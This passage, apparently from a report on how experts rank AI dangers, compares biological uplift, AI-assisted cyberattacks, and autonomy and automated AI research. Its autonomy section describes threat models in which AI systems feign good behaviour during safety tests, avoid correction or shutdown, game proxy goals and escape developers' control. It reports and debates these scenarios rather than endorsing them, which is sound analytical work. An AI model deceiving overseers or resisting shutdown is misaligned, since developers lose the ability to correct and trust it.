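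Forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose reasons Williams summarises, often doubted that biological weapons have much strategic value for governments, since nobody can aim them well and other weapons are easier to control. Some replied that groups seeking mass death might see indiscriminate harm as an advantage, and that states without nuclear weapons might want them as a deterrent.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit* (2026) argues that a state's beliefs about its rivals may do more to drive a weapons programme than AI's capabilities. If China believed the US was trying to lock it out of a powerful technology, it might assume hostile aims in biology as well and respond in kind. On this view, a government could start a programme because it misread a rival, even if no AI model had improved at biology. That would be a reason to put diplomacy ahead of capability testing for state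 programmes, but the argument doesn't apply to the danger from individuals.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative notes that in September 2026 Anthropic documented, for the first time, incidents of misuse that could support the development of biological weapons, and that Google reported one user who tried to create a guide to making such a weapon. These reports weaken the claim that nobody is interested in misusing AI this way, but they don't show how many people would attempt an attack. A user's purpose is also hard to judge from a request for information, because biologists need the same knowledge for medicine.

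### Chat models or biological design tools

Specialists who agree that AI raises biological risk can still worry about different kinds of AI. At a meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), several participants were most concerned about general-purpose language models, which mainly affect how many people could carry out an attack because they give a wide range of users knowledge and help with problems. Others focused on how biological design tools, specialised systems that predict or propose biological structures, could increase what sophisticated actors can achieve, which would mainly affect how bad an attack could be.

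People first doubted that chat models added much risk because search engines already existed. A biosecurity expert in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers* thought that people could use Google to find anything a language model could tell them, but saw some risk that models would make practical know-how easier to get. Götting considers the comparison with search misleading, since receiving one complete answer is very different from looking for the pieces and probably failing. Models' success on the virology test supports Götting, because virologists found its questions difficult even with internet access.

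Design tools have the opposite limitation. They can do what no amount of reading could, but they are hard to use without training. Transformer's reporter, who has a PhD in neuroscience, looked up a protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure predictor, and could make little sense of the results. The anonymous expert pointed out that AlphaFold hadn't transformed biology several years after its release. More recent work makes the tools look less harmless. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, cites scientists' use of AI to produce novel viruses as a reason to build layered defences before the capability advances further. Producing a new virus is still a long way from producing one that could cause a pandemic, and experts interviewed by Transformer doubted that even the best virologists could custom-build such a virus with the models of early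 2026.

Righetti estimates that an AI coach for laboratory work and planning would raise expected deaths to 14,000 a year, and that adding AI that can help discover new viruses would raise them to 50,000. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about sophisticated attackers than about novices. If they are right, trials with novices could keep showing little uplift while the risk from trained scientists grows.

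The distinction may not last. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects AI agents to run specialised biological tools on a user's behalf and explain the results in plain language. A novice would then not need to know which tool to use or how to read its output. The 2025 forecasting study covered language models, so it gives little guidance on how much combining them with biological tools would add.

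### What safeguards would change

The experts in the 2025 study thought safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI. Their median estimate was 1.25% when they assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a virus. It fell to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies protected their models against jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) and kept the models' weights private, and that sellers of synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders.

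Some of the measures that forecast assumes are not in place. Anyone can adapt an open model in private, and Axios notes that such models are improving rapidly. When Transformer's article appeared, the US had no legal requirement to screen orders of synthetic DNA. Most biological design tools are open-source, and RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that those with more potential for misuse were at least as openly available as the rest. Still, quite a few scientists consider existing safeguards sufficient, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (2026), an article in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition.

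Screening DNA orders works at the point where a design has to become a physical object, whether the attacker got the design from a chat model, a specialised tool or a textbook. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the vast majority of measures worth taking against biological risk have nothing to do with AI. Batalis agreed that closing basic gaps in biological defence would do the most good. Someone could therefore believe that a pathogen is the worst thing AI might help a person make, and still fund DNA screening or public health before spending money on the AI models themselves.

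## The case for putting cyber capabilities first

People who rank cyber capabilities first can point to attacks that are already happening. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency thinks the new tools work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly, learn from failures immediately and cost little to run on a large scale.

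One argument for putting cyber capabilities first is that attacks are cheap to repeat, because software is easy to copy. Someone with an AI agent that can break into one company can run more copies of it against other companies for little more than the price of the computing. Making a biological virus takes a laboratory, materials and practice, and a second attempt costs about as much as the first.

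Some possible targets of cyberattacks, such as hospitals, water companies and power grids, keep people alive and depend on software, much of it old. The NCSC expects attackers to use AI by 2028 to exploit known weaknesses in old technology across critical infrastructure, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, a report on a speech by the agency's head. Murray and colleagues say that cybersecurity could serve as an early warning for other AI risks, because AI already gives cyber attackers meaningful help.

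Surveys offer some support for putting cyber capabilities first. Forecasters on the 2026 panel named cyberattacks among the most likely causes of a major AI harm event. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' survey chose weapons and cyberattacks as their top concern, though that category also includes biological weapons.

### Large losses, few deaths

The main objection is that cyberattacks have cost a lot of money but killed few people. Companies can restore their files, and banks can refund their customers. Most criminals want to be paid, so they have little reason to kill anyone. Governments have more reason to attack infrastructure. In the speech that RUSI reported, the NCSC's head attributed 75% of attacks on British infrastructure to hostile states. But governments also have reasons to hold back. In Murray and colleagues' two power-grid scenarios, the attackers want to do serious economic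 damage without provoking all-out retaliation. If restraint prevents the worst attacks, better AI may not make them much more likely.

The usual reply is that cyberattacks cause deaths by stopping services people depend on. In a speech about the risks facing the UK, the head of the country's National Cyber Security Centre singled out a ransomware attack on Synnovis, a supplier to the National Health Service, which "had a significant impact on citizens". (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Cybercrime statistics mostly count complaints and money, so they may miss a patient who dies because a hospital had to postpone treatment.

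This reply shows that cyberattacks can kill, but not that they can kill as many people as a pandemic. In the larger of the two grid scenarios, about a million customers lose power. If that means 2.5 million people, and one in 10,000 of them dies as a result, the attack kills 250. That is five times the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a major harm event, but the MIT panel's threshold for a catastrophe is a million deaths. To kill that many people, an attack would probably have to cut off essential services for weeks, or hit so many places at once that repair crews couldn't cope. AI could make simultaneous attacks easier, but no cyberattack has come close to causing disruption on that scale.

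### Nine models of an attack

*Scalable Delphi* (2026), a paper about using language models to simulate expert panels, describes AI-enabled hacking as one of the most developed areas of AI risk modelling. The most detailed example is a December 2025 study by Murray and colleagues, published with the organisation SaferAI. They built nine models, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a type of attack. For each model, they estimated the four factors of expected harm (attackers, attempts, chance of success and damage) with and without AI.

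| Attack | Attacker | Target | Expected harm with the AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice fraud | An amateur with up to $1,000 | Small and medium-sized organisations | Higher |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized organisations | Higher |
| Theft and sale of passwords | One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized companies | Higher |
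| Overloading online services | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers, telecoms companies | Higher |
| Ransomware | About ten people with about $1 million | A small or medium-sized company | Higher |
| Ransomware | About ten people with about $1 million | A large company | Lower |
| Sabotage | A leading state-level group | A regional electricity company | Higher |
| Sabotage | A leading state-level group | A major electricity company | Higher |
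| Espionage | A top government unit | A defence contractor | Lower |

Invoice fraud increased the most. There was no clear sign that AI helps weak attackers more than strong ones, or that it works mainly through any one of the four factors.

Murray and colleagues chose scenarios that were realistic, had mostly happened before and seemed likely to get worse with AI. This gave them past data to use, but it excludes entirely new kinds of attack. They acknowledge that attacks on infrastructure could kill people, but they measured all harm in dollars, so their models can't settle the dispute about deaths. The models also leave out improvements in defence, so the increases they estimate may be too large.

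The "AI of late 2025" is also well out of date. Murray and colleagues measured AI's skill with the benchmarks Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-competition puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws that had earned their finders a reward. Their baseline assumes AI that can't solve even the easiest task they considered. By October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve about 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer tested. In December 2026, the NCSC warned in its blog post *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the continuing progress of leading models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

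### Where the nine experts disagreed

Human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attack on a smaller company. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. The specialists had ten quantities and probabilities to estimate, each for five benchmark tasks of rising difficulty. A full set was 50 estimates per person, but the researchers skipped steps that were already very likely to succeed without AI.

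For each estimate, the specialists gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. They then met online to discuss their reasons, with superforecasters leading the discussion, and answered again.

The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about an attacker's chance of completing a given step. Their estimates of quantities also spread out as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their estimates of probabilities did not. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. If a step already succeeds 50% of the time, AI can at most double its chance of success, but the number of attackers isn't so tightly limited.

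Many of the experts' reasons had more to do with criminals and their victims than with AI:

- **Number of attackers.** Some thought AI couldn't remove the hardest barrier, which is getting accepted by an established ransomware group. One such group asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected new gangs to work alone in countries with weak law enforcement, but some doubted that victims would take an unknown gang's threats seriously.
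- **Attempts per year.** AI could automate the slowest technical work. But gangs might not want to carry out many more attacks, because doing so could attract attention.
- **Chance of success.** Most agreed that AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help attackers get in, whereas AI able to solve the hardest might make success at that stage almost certain. They were much less sure that a model good at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom.
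- **Damage.** Gangs already set ransoms according to what a company can afford, which limits how much more they could demand. On the other side, some experts imagined crueller extortion, such as threats to harm hospital patients.

A better hacking benchmark would help with the third dispute, but it wouldn't measure how much attention a gang is willing to risk or how much a frightened hospital would pay.

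The experts also differed in how consistently they gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group average. Murray and colleagues found that the correlation between range width and distance from the average was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, with an average of 0.38. An expert with a correlation of 0.08 is about as confident when disagreeing with the group as when agreeing with it. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because the whole group could be wrong.

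Some answers look like mistakes. One expert's estimate of a quantity with AI was a third of the baseline, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same estimate for every level of task difficulty. In a panel of nine, one such answer can noticeably change the spread of estimates.

### How small disagreements multiply

In this invented example, two experts start from the same baseline and estimate how a new AI model would change the four factors:

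| | Without AI | First expert | Second expert | Ratio between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking groups | 200 | 220 | 400 | 1.8 |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Chance of success | 15% | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $500,000 | $1 million | 2 |
| Expected harm per year | $150 million | $220 million | $2.4 billion | 10.9 |

The experts' estimates of each factor differ by no more than twofold, but their totals differ 11-fold. They disagree even more about how much harm AI adds. The first expert attributes $70 million a year to AI and the second $2.25 billion, 32 times as much.

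The totals are so far apart because the second expert is more worried about every factor. If experts typically differed by a factor of two on each of the four, but independently, some of the differences would cancel out and the typical gap between their totals would be about a factor of four. This is because the combined size of independent differences, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with the square root of the number of factors. If all the differences were in the same direction, the gap would be a factor of 2⁴, or 16.

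Murray and colleagues allow for this when they combine the estimates. Their simulation repeatedly picks one expert at random and draws all the values from that expert's ranges, so if an expert is pessimistic about every value, the simulated outcome reflects that. In the ransomware scenario, more than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes were below the mean harm. The distribution became more heavy-tailed as the AI became more capable.

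### Simulated experts were more cautious

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each of them. One human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

In the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and these gaps also compounded, so the humans predicted much larger increases in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large. The simulated experts also agreed with one another more closely. This may reflect real agreement, or it may be because one model simulated all five experts and didn't produce five different opinions.

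They were also sometimes inconsistent, predicting that AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than AI able to solve an easier one, even though their instructions said the more capable AI could solve the easier tasks too.

Narrow ranges may also explain part of the surprising fall in expected harm from espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. For quantities, Murray and colleagues calculated the mean from the lowest value *a*, the most likely value *m* and the highest value *b*:

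mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6

Suppose the baseline runs from 1 to 20 with a most likely value of 2, which gives a mean of about 4.8. If a simulated expert keeps 2 as the most likely value but narrows the range to between 1 and 3, the mean drops to 2. Expected harm falls by more than half, even though the expert hasn't predicted that attackers will do worse. The simulated experts did argue that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down, but Murray and colleagues think that both this and the narrower ranges contributed to the lower estimates.

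Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their comparison with the human experts suggests that the simulated estimates of total harm are probably too low, but it included only one scenario and nine people.

### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel forecast the cybercrime losses that people report to the FBI, which are much easier to check than its forecasts of catastrophe. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. Experts made these forecasts for the same slow and rapid scenarios of AI progress that the panel used for its catastrophe forecasts.

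| Year | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

The experts forecast that rapid AI progress would increase losses in 2031 by about half. In that scenario, they saw a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93 billion or more. Many expected deception to drive the increase, through deepfakes, automated selection of victims and messages tailored to each one. Those who forecast high losses argued that AI favours attackers because old systems and human habits are hard to change.

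Even the forecast for rapid progress is lower than the recent trend. Reported losses grew by about 27% a year between 2022 and 2025, and at that rate would reach about $86 billion in 2031. The median expert's forecast of $70 billion under rapid progress implies growth of about 22% a year, and the $46 billion forecast under slow progress implies about 14%. Either the experts expect something to slow cybercrime, or they didn't give the trend much weight.

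AI's current share of the losses appears small. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article about the bureau's annual report, reports 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025 and $893 million in losses, about 4% of total losses. It calls this figure a minimum. Victims can't always tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share is probably higher, but nobody knows by how much.

### What the attacks of 2026 can settle

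In 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre forecast that AI would almost certainly make parts of cyberattacks more effective and efficient, and that attacks would become more frequent and intense as a result. The evidence was still mixed in early November 2026. Martin (2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*) reports that technology companies were fixing hundreds of software flaws in a single update, but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting such flaws.

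Three weeks later, the NCSC announced the marked rise. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a public notice of December 5, says that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. (A presidential order requires the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had also responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

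These reports fit the forecast, but they contain few numbers. "Numerous" could mean 20 attacks or 2,000, and none of the three agencies estimates how many would have happened without AI. Some of the autumn's most alarming events may not have been attacks. Skinner notes that officials blamed technical faults for most of November's large computer outages, although the US Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident.

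The reports are more useful for the narrower disputes among Murray and colleagues' experts. The NCSC found that AI makes attacks cheap to run at scale, which supports those who expected more attempts. It also found that the current tools are "noisy", and so easy to detect, which supports those who thought gangs would hesitate to attack more often. The agency said attackers were exploiting only familiar weaknesses, and that good security practice could prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. If so, AI has so far increased the number and speed of attacks more than it has created new kinds of attack.

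Even experts at the same agency emphasise different things. The NCSC's annual review says that defenders will keep a structural advantage because they own their systems and can change them. David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term. Both could be right, because organisations that can fix their systems may still take years to do so.

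This record narrows the disagreement more than any evidence available in biology. Hackers attempt attacks every day, while biologists still argue about whether more than a handful of people would ever attempt a biological attack. Forecasts of cybercrime can also be tested sooner. If the FBI keeps to its usual timetable, it will publish its figure for 2026 cybercrime losses in spring 2027. If that figure is $22 billion or $45 billion, the panel will know that it misjudged the trend, but not how much of the error was due to AI.

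The estimates in the 2025 biorisk study can't be tested in this way. If 2028 passes without a large epidemic, that will be only slight evidence for an estimate of 0.3% over one of 1.5%.

The data on cybercrime have large gaps, though. Murray and colleagues cite an estimate of hundreds of billions of dollars in total cybercrime damage, many times what victims report to the FBI. They found that different sources gave very different values for the same statistic, partly because companies keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations and criminals don't publish their failures.

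The record also consists mostly of fraud, theft and extortion, which are not the main reason for ranking cyber above biology as a threat to life. The NCSC considers it "highly likely" that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure by 2028. Such an attack would confirm that AI can help criminals reach these systems. But if engineers restored the service within a day, experts could still disagree about whether a longer or wider failure would kill hundreds of people or hundreds of thousands.

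## The case for putting autonomy, deception and automated AI research first

People who rank autonomy, deception and automated AI research first worry that AI systems could cause a catastrophe without a human attacker, whereas biological attacks and cyberattacks need somebody who wants to do harm. Developers might lose the ability to correct or switch off a system that can pursue a goal for weeks, hide what it is doing and help build more capable successors.

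Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes a version of the argument from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, in which training selects systems that appear to do what their developers want. A system with a different goal, even one that didn't involve hating people, would have a reason to appear that way too, since good behaviour would keep it in operation and gain it control over resources it could use later. Developers might notice nothing wrong until some unusual event weakened their control, and then many systems might start pursuing their real goals at the same time.

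Deception makes this danger hard to detect, because a deceptive AI might behave better during a safety test, which most dangerous products don't do. Attempts to avoid correction could also be much more common than attempted biological attacks, which sceptics note are rare. If companies gave AI agents 100 million long tasks a year, and an agent tried to avoid correction in one task out of ten million, there would be ten attempts a year without anyone intending harm. Righetti's estimate for people with laboratory biology PhDs implies one attempt every 22 years. An attempt still has to succeed, so people who hold this view also need a reason to expect that AI will outgrow its developers' ability to stop it, and many point to automated research.

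### Why AI research could multiply every other ability

An AI system that gets better at AI research, unlike one that gets better only at hacking, can help produce successors that are better at hacking, biology, persuasion and AI research itself. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement.

Automated AI research would also leave less time to respond. If research went five times as fast, AI would make as much progress in two years as it now makes in ten, and a law or a technical safeguard might take those two years to prepare. Someone who thinks an engineered virus is the worst thing AI could help to make can still rank automated research first, because it affects how soon AI can provide that help.

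Whether the loop speeds up or fizzles out depends on how much each generation of AI accelerates research and how much harder the next advance is:

time for next generation = time for last generation × (increase in difficulty / increase in research speed)

Suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop. If each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast and the next advance is 1.2 times as hard, each generation takes 80% as long as the one before, and ten generations take about four and a half years instead of ten. If each generation instead makes research 1.2 times as fast and the next advance is 1.5 times as hard, each generation takes 25% longer than the last, so progress slows even though AI is doing more of the work.

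Anthropic described three scenarios for AI progress in a June 2026 paper, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. In the most extreme, full recursive self-improvement, only computing power limits the pace. Rare cases of misalignment could then compound, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". Anthropic thought it more likely that efficiency gains would compound while people still chose the direction of research. By September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more alarmed. cnBeta's *Google被传接近实现“递归自我改进”突破 AI行业减速呼声引发新争议* (2026) reports his view that recursive self-improvement had begun to appear across the industry, and that human understanding and supervision might not keep up if it got out of control.

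Other specialists see little to fear in the same automation. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on an expert workshop that the Georgetown research centre held in July 2025. According to the report, some observers expect a rapid acceleration that weakens human control, while others regard AI's use in research as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". Participants disagreed about how likely the extreme scenarios were, but the report still calls increasingly automated research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

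### What AI researchers expected in 2023

Grace and colleagues put a version of the argument to some of the researchers they surveyed. It assumes that machines can already do every task better and more cheaply than people. If AI then does nearly all research and development, the argument goes, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. The median respondent gave this about an even chance of being broadly correct. Two further questions asked about particular dates:

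| Outcome | Median, 2 years after such machines | Median, 30 years after |
|---|---|---|
| Explosive improvement in global technology | 20% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions | 10% | 60% |

So the typical researcher expected a large acceleration eventually, but probably not one that would overwhelm institutions within two years. All but one of these medians were the same in 2016.

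The result that fits this ranking least well is that researchers thought power-seeking was the least likely of 11 traits that leading AI systems might have in 2043. But a median estimate below 50% can still be far from negligible, and Grace and colleagues describe all 11 traits as having a relatively high chance.

Other answers fit the worried position better. About 82% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that such systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Those ways could include acquiring money, computing power or access that nobody meant to grant, so respondents who expected the general behaviour but not this example may have had milder surprises in mind. On another question, 61% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would know an AI system's true reasons for a choice. If they are right, a hidden aim could be hard to recognise.

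Researchers also expected their own work to be hard to automate. When Grace and colleagues asked them to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, 91 of the written answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, more than in any other category.

### Forecasts of automated research

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports results from the LEAP panel's fourth wave, in November and December 2025. The main forecasts are about indirect signs of automation, such as AI's coding ability and how much value a company can create with few employees.

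| Question | Median expert | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems, 2026 | 14% | |
| The same, by the end of 2030 | 33% | Top quarter of superforecasters: at least 60% |
| Value per employee at top AI companies, end of 2030 | $20 million | $32 million by the end of 2040 |
| Three companies with at most five employees, each worth $10 billion | Even chance by the end of 2032 | Superforecasters: 2033; public: 2031 |

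Value per employee was $14.2 million when the panel answered, so the median forecast for 2030 is only about 40% higher. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it would be $13 million or less and a 25% chance that it would be $21 million or more. These figures describe a typical expert's own uncertainty, not disagreement among experts. None of these medians suggests that experts expected AI to replace most of a leading laboratory's staff by 2030. But value per employee is an imperfect sign of research progress, because a stock market bubble could raise it and a crash could lower it.

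The coding forecast was out of date soon after the survey closed, when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, the level the median expert had expected by the end of 2030. A reader pointed out that 33% meant five problems out of 15, and that earlier models had together already solved three of them, though none had solved more than one. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than the jump in the best individual score, but the experts were forecasting that score, and their forecast was far too low.

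The panel came closer on autonomy, but its forecasts still look slow. METR, a non-profit organisation, measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete by how long they would take a human expert. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in April and May 2026 the median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model could complete tasks of three hours and six minutes. The median expert expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028.

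According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the length of such tasks that AI can complete has recently doubled about every four months. At that rate, AI would go from three-hour tasks to eight-hour tasks in less than six months. Eight hours of programming is still much less than a research project, which can take months and may fail for reasons that only become clear near the end.

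Forecasters who were more worried about AI have a better record on this subject, at least for one year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes from machines that surpass people at everything. Their median forecasts for 2025 on benchmarks of AI research were mostly accurate. This is some evidence for their views on how fast AI will progress, but they could still be wrong about whether people will lose control.

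### The most worried disagree about the path

Even people who work full-time on these dangers have not agreed on how a catastrophe would happen. For *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a questionnaire to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations in August 2020, and 75 replied. It asked them to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other".

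Three scenarios involved loss of control. In the first, a single hostile system quickly becomes able to dominate the world. The second is Christiano's account of many systems that seek influence and later fail catastrophically. In the third, AI pursues goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a robot police officer that is told to reduce the crime rate and responds by making crimes harder to report. The other two scenarios were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI.

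The median was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five scenarios and 20% for "other". Individual answers varied widely, so the similar medians do not show that respondents agreed the scenarios were about equally likely. Every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. For the single hostile system, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%. The median confidence rating was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

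When Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added up each person's answers for the three loss-of-control scenarios, the median total was 50%, well above the sum of the three separate medians. For example, if one hypothetical researcher gives the three scenarios 40%, 5% and 5%, another gives 5%, 40% and 5%, and a third gives 5%, 5% and 40%, the median for each scenario is 5%, but everyone's total is 50%. A panel can consider loss of control the leading danger while disagreeing completely about its form. Splitting it into three entries hides this shared concern, much as the MIT list's separate entries for disinformation and related dangers did.

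Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expected war and misuse to rank higher, because people could cause a catastrophe with AI before a system capable of taking over exists. That is a good reason to put biology or hacking first, unless automated research shortens the time until such a system exists. The survey also predates ChatGPT, its scenarios overlap, and Clarke, Carlier and Schuett called the results only "signposts". By then, 69% of respondents said they had already become less convinced by the scenario of a single hostile AI system since entering the field.

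### Why sceptics rank it lower

One objection is that the dangerous motives may never arise. Staying in operation is useful only to a system that cares about something beyond its present task, and training a model to write good code needn't make it care about anything else. On this view, people who expect hidden aims are assuming that a very different kind of mind will follow the pattern of human ambition. The usual answer is that companies want agents for longer and longer projects, and an agent that is switched off in the second month of a six-month project fails. But an agent could learn that people sometimes cancel projects, just as it learns other limits on its work. Nobody has shown whether training would lead a far more capable system to treat being switched off as a failure or as one of those limits.

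Sceptics also doubt that automated research would speed up progress very much. Researchers need to run experiments, and experiments need chips and time. If AI can speed up a share *s* of the work by a factor *k* and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − s) + s/k]

If AI makes half of the work ten times as fast, research as a whole goes only 1.8 times as fast. Even if that half took no time, the overall speed would only double. To make research ten times as fast, AI would have to speed up more than 90% of the process, including the experiments.

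The 2023 survey gives this objection some support. Researchers judged that a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed the previous decade's AI progress the most, and that less researcher effort or slower progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered 0% or 100%. The LEAP panel's median expert also expected the world's largest data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 gigawatts in 2030, or about 17% a year. Computing power should grow faster than that, because chips will do more with each watt, but it is unlikely to grow tenfold in a year or two.

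People who expect a rapid acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. If AI could choose experiments well enough to need only a tenth as many, the same chips would support ten times the progress. The dispute is therefore partly about whether AI can tell in advance which ideas are worth testing.

The last objection is that there is no historical base rate, because no AI system has permanently escaped human control. As with extinction, this is a fair reason to distrust precise estimates. But the absence of such an escape is weak evidence of safety, because systems that can work alone for hours are so new. Even if the chance of a disaster were 50% a year, there would be a 25% chance of two years passing without one.

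### How much AI research AI does now

The developments of 2026 bear mainly on the objection about speed. By June, Claude was writing at least 80% of the code at Anthropic, according to The Next Web. Someone still has to decide what the code should do, and Anthropic also tested Claude's judgment. At difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is the most direct evidence about judgment, although picking the next step is easier than choosing a research programme that proves useful a year later.

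In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Mythos Preview roughly quadrupled their output. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not yet believe the speed had doubled. Staff may have overestimated their gains. But both statements could be true, because if AI quadruples the speed of less than two-thirds of the work, the research as a whole goes less than twice as fast. Sceptics predicted that the remaining work would be a bottleneck, though this will matter less if AI takes over more of that remaining work.

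Google DeepMind has given two accounts of AI's role in its research that are harder to reconcile. Google's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI was automating some components while humans remained involved. At the end of November, Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, reported an interview in which Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a significant factor in the laboratory's recent advances. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, adds that AI now helps to design models, tune their settings, generate training data and find errors, and that Kavukcuoglu credited it with faster releases as well as better models. Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs on its own.

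The accounts may differ partly because they measure different things. Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between October 13 and November 18, but they offered different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can produce variants quickly without making discoveries quickly. AI could also improve every model without much shortening the whole process. Timing may also explain some of the difference, since the October report came out before three of the four releases, though a few weeks is a short time for such a large change.

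The companies may exaggerate how much their AI contributes to impress investors, or understate it to reach a reassuring conclusion in a safety report. cnBeta notes that critics suspect the leading companies of calling for a slowdown to obtain rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. That is a reason to discount Amodei's warnings somewhat, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would put its own speed-up at less than double, which makes the danger look less urgent.

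## The case that social effects and deployment matter more than any dangerous capability

Some experts worry more about a gradual change in who holds power, which AI could bring about without killing anyone, than about a disaster everybody would notice, such as an engineered epidemic, a power cut or an escaped AI system. Others think an AI system's abilities are a poor guide to the harm it will do, because so much depends on who adopts it and on the institutions and defences around it. Both groups doubt that ranking capabilities is much use, but they differ in how much they trust those institutions to cope.

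### How AI could entrench rulers and companies

Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Saeri and colleagues cite an argument that power is spread as widely as it is today because states and economies need human labour, thought and consent. If AI replaces people in these roles, strikes, boycotts and votes may lose their force.

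The panellists in that study gave more immediate reasons for rating power centralisation highly. One imagined the three largest AI companies selling their data to a government for surveillance. The same panellist also imagined people handing so many decisions to two companies' AI tools that the owners gain influence over everyone else. Another noted that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, made up 38% of its value and were mainly AI companies, though this might be a bubble. A third thought precautions would do little because the companies that build AI are also best placed to profit from it, so their lead reinforces itself.

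Panellists who rated competitive dynamics highly often saw them as a cause of other dangers. One expected companies to release models they privately thought harmful, as car and chemical manufacturers had done with their products. Another raised their scores after reading colleagues' comments, reasoning that many severe scenarios begin with somebody cutting corners on safety.

These comments describe very different harms, though. One panellist saw a risk of "severe" harm from power centralisation because large companies could squeeze out AI start-ups, costing investors up to $10 billion. The study's definition covers both concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits, so the high rating doesn't show how many panellists expected AI to entrench a ruler.

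### Forecasts of democratic backsliding

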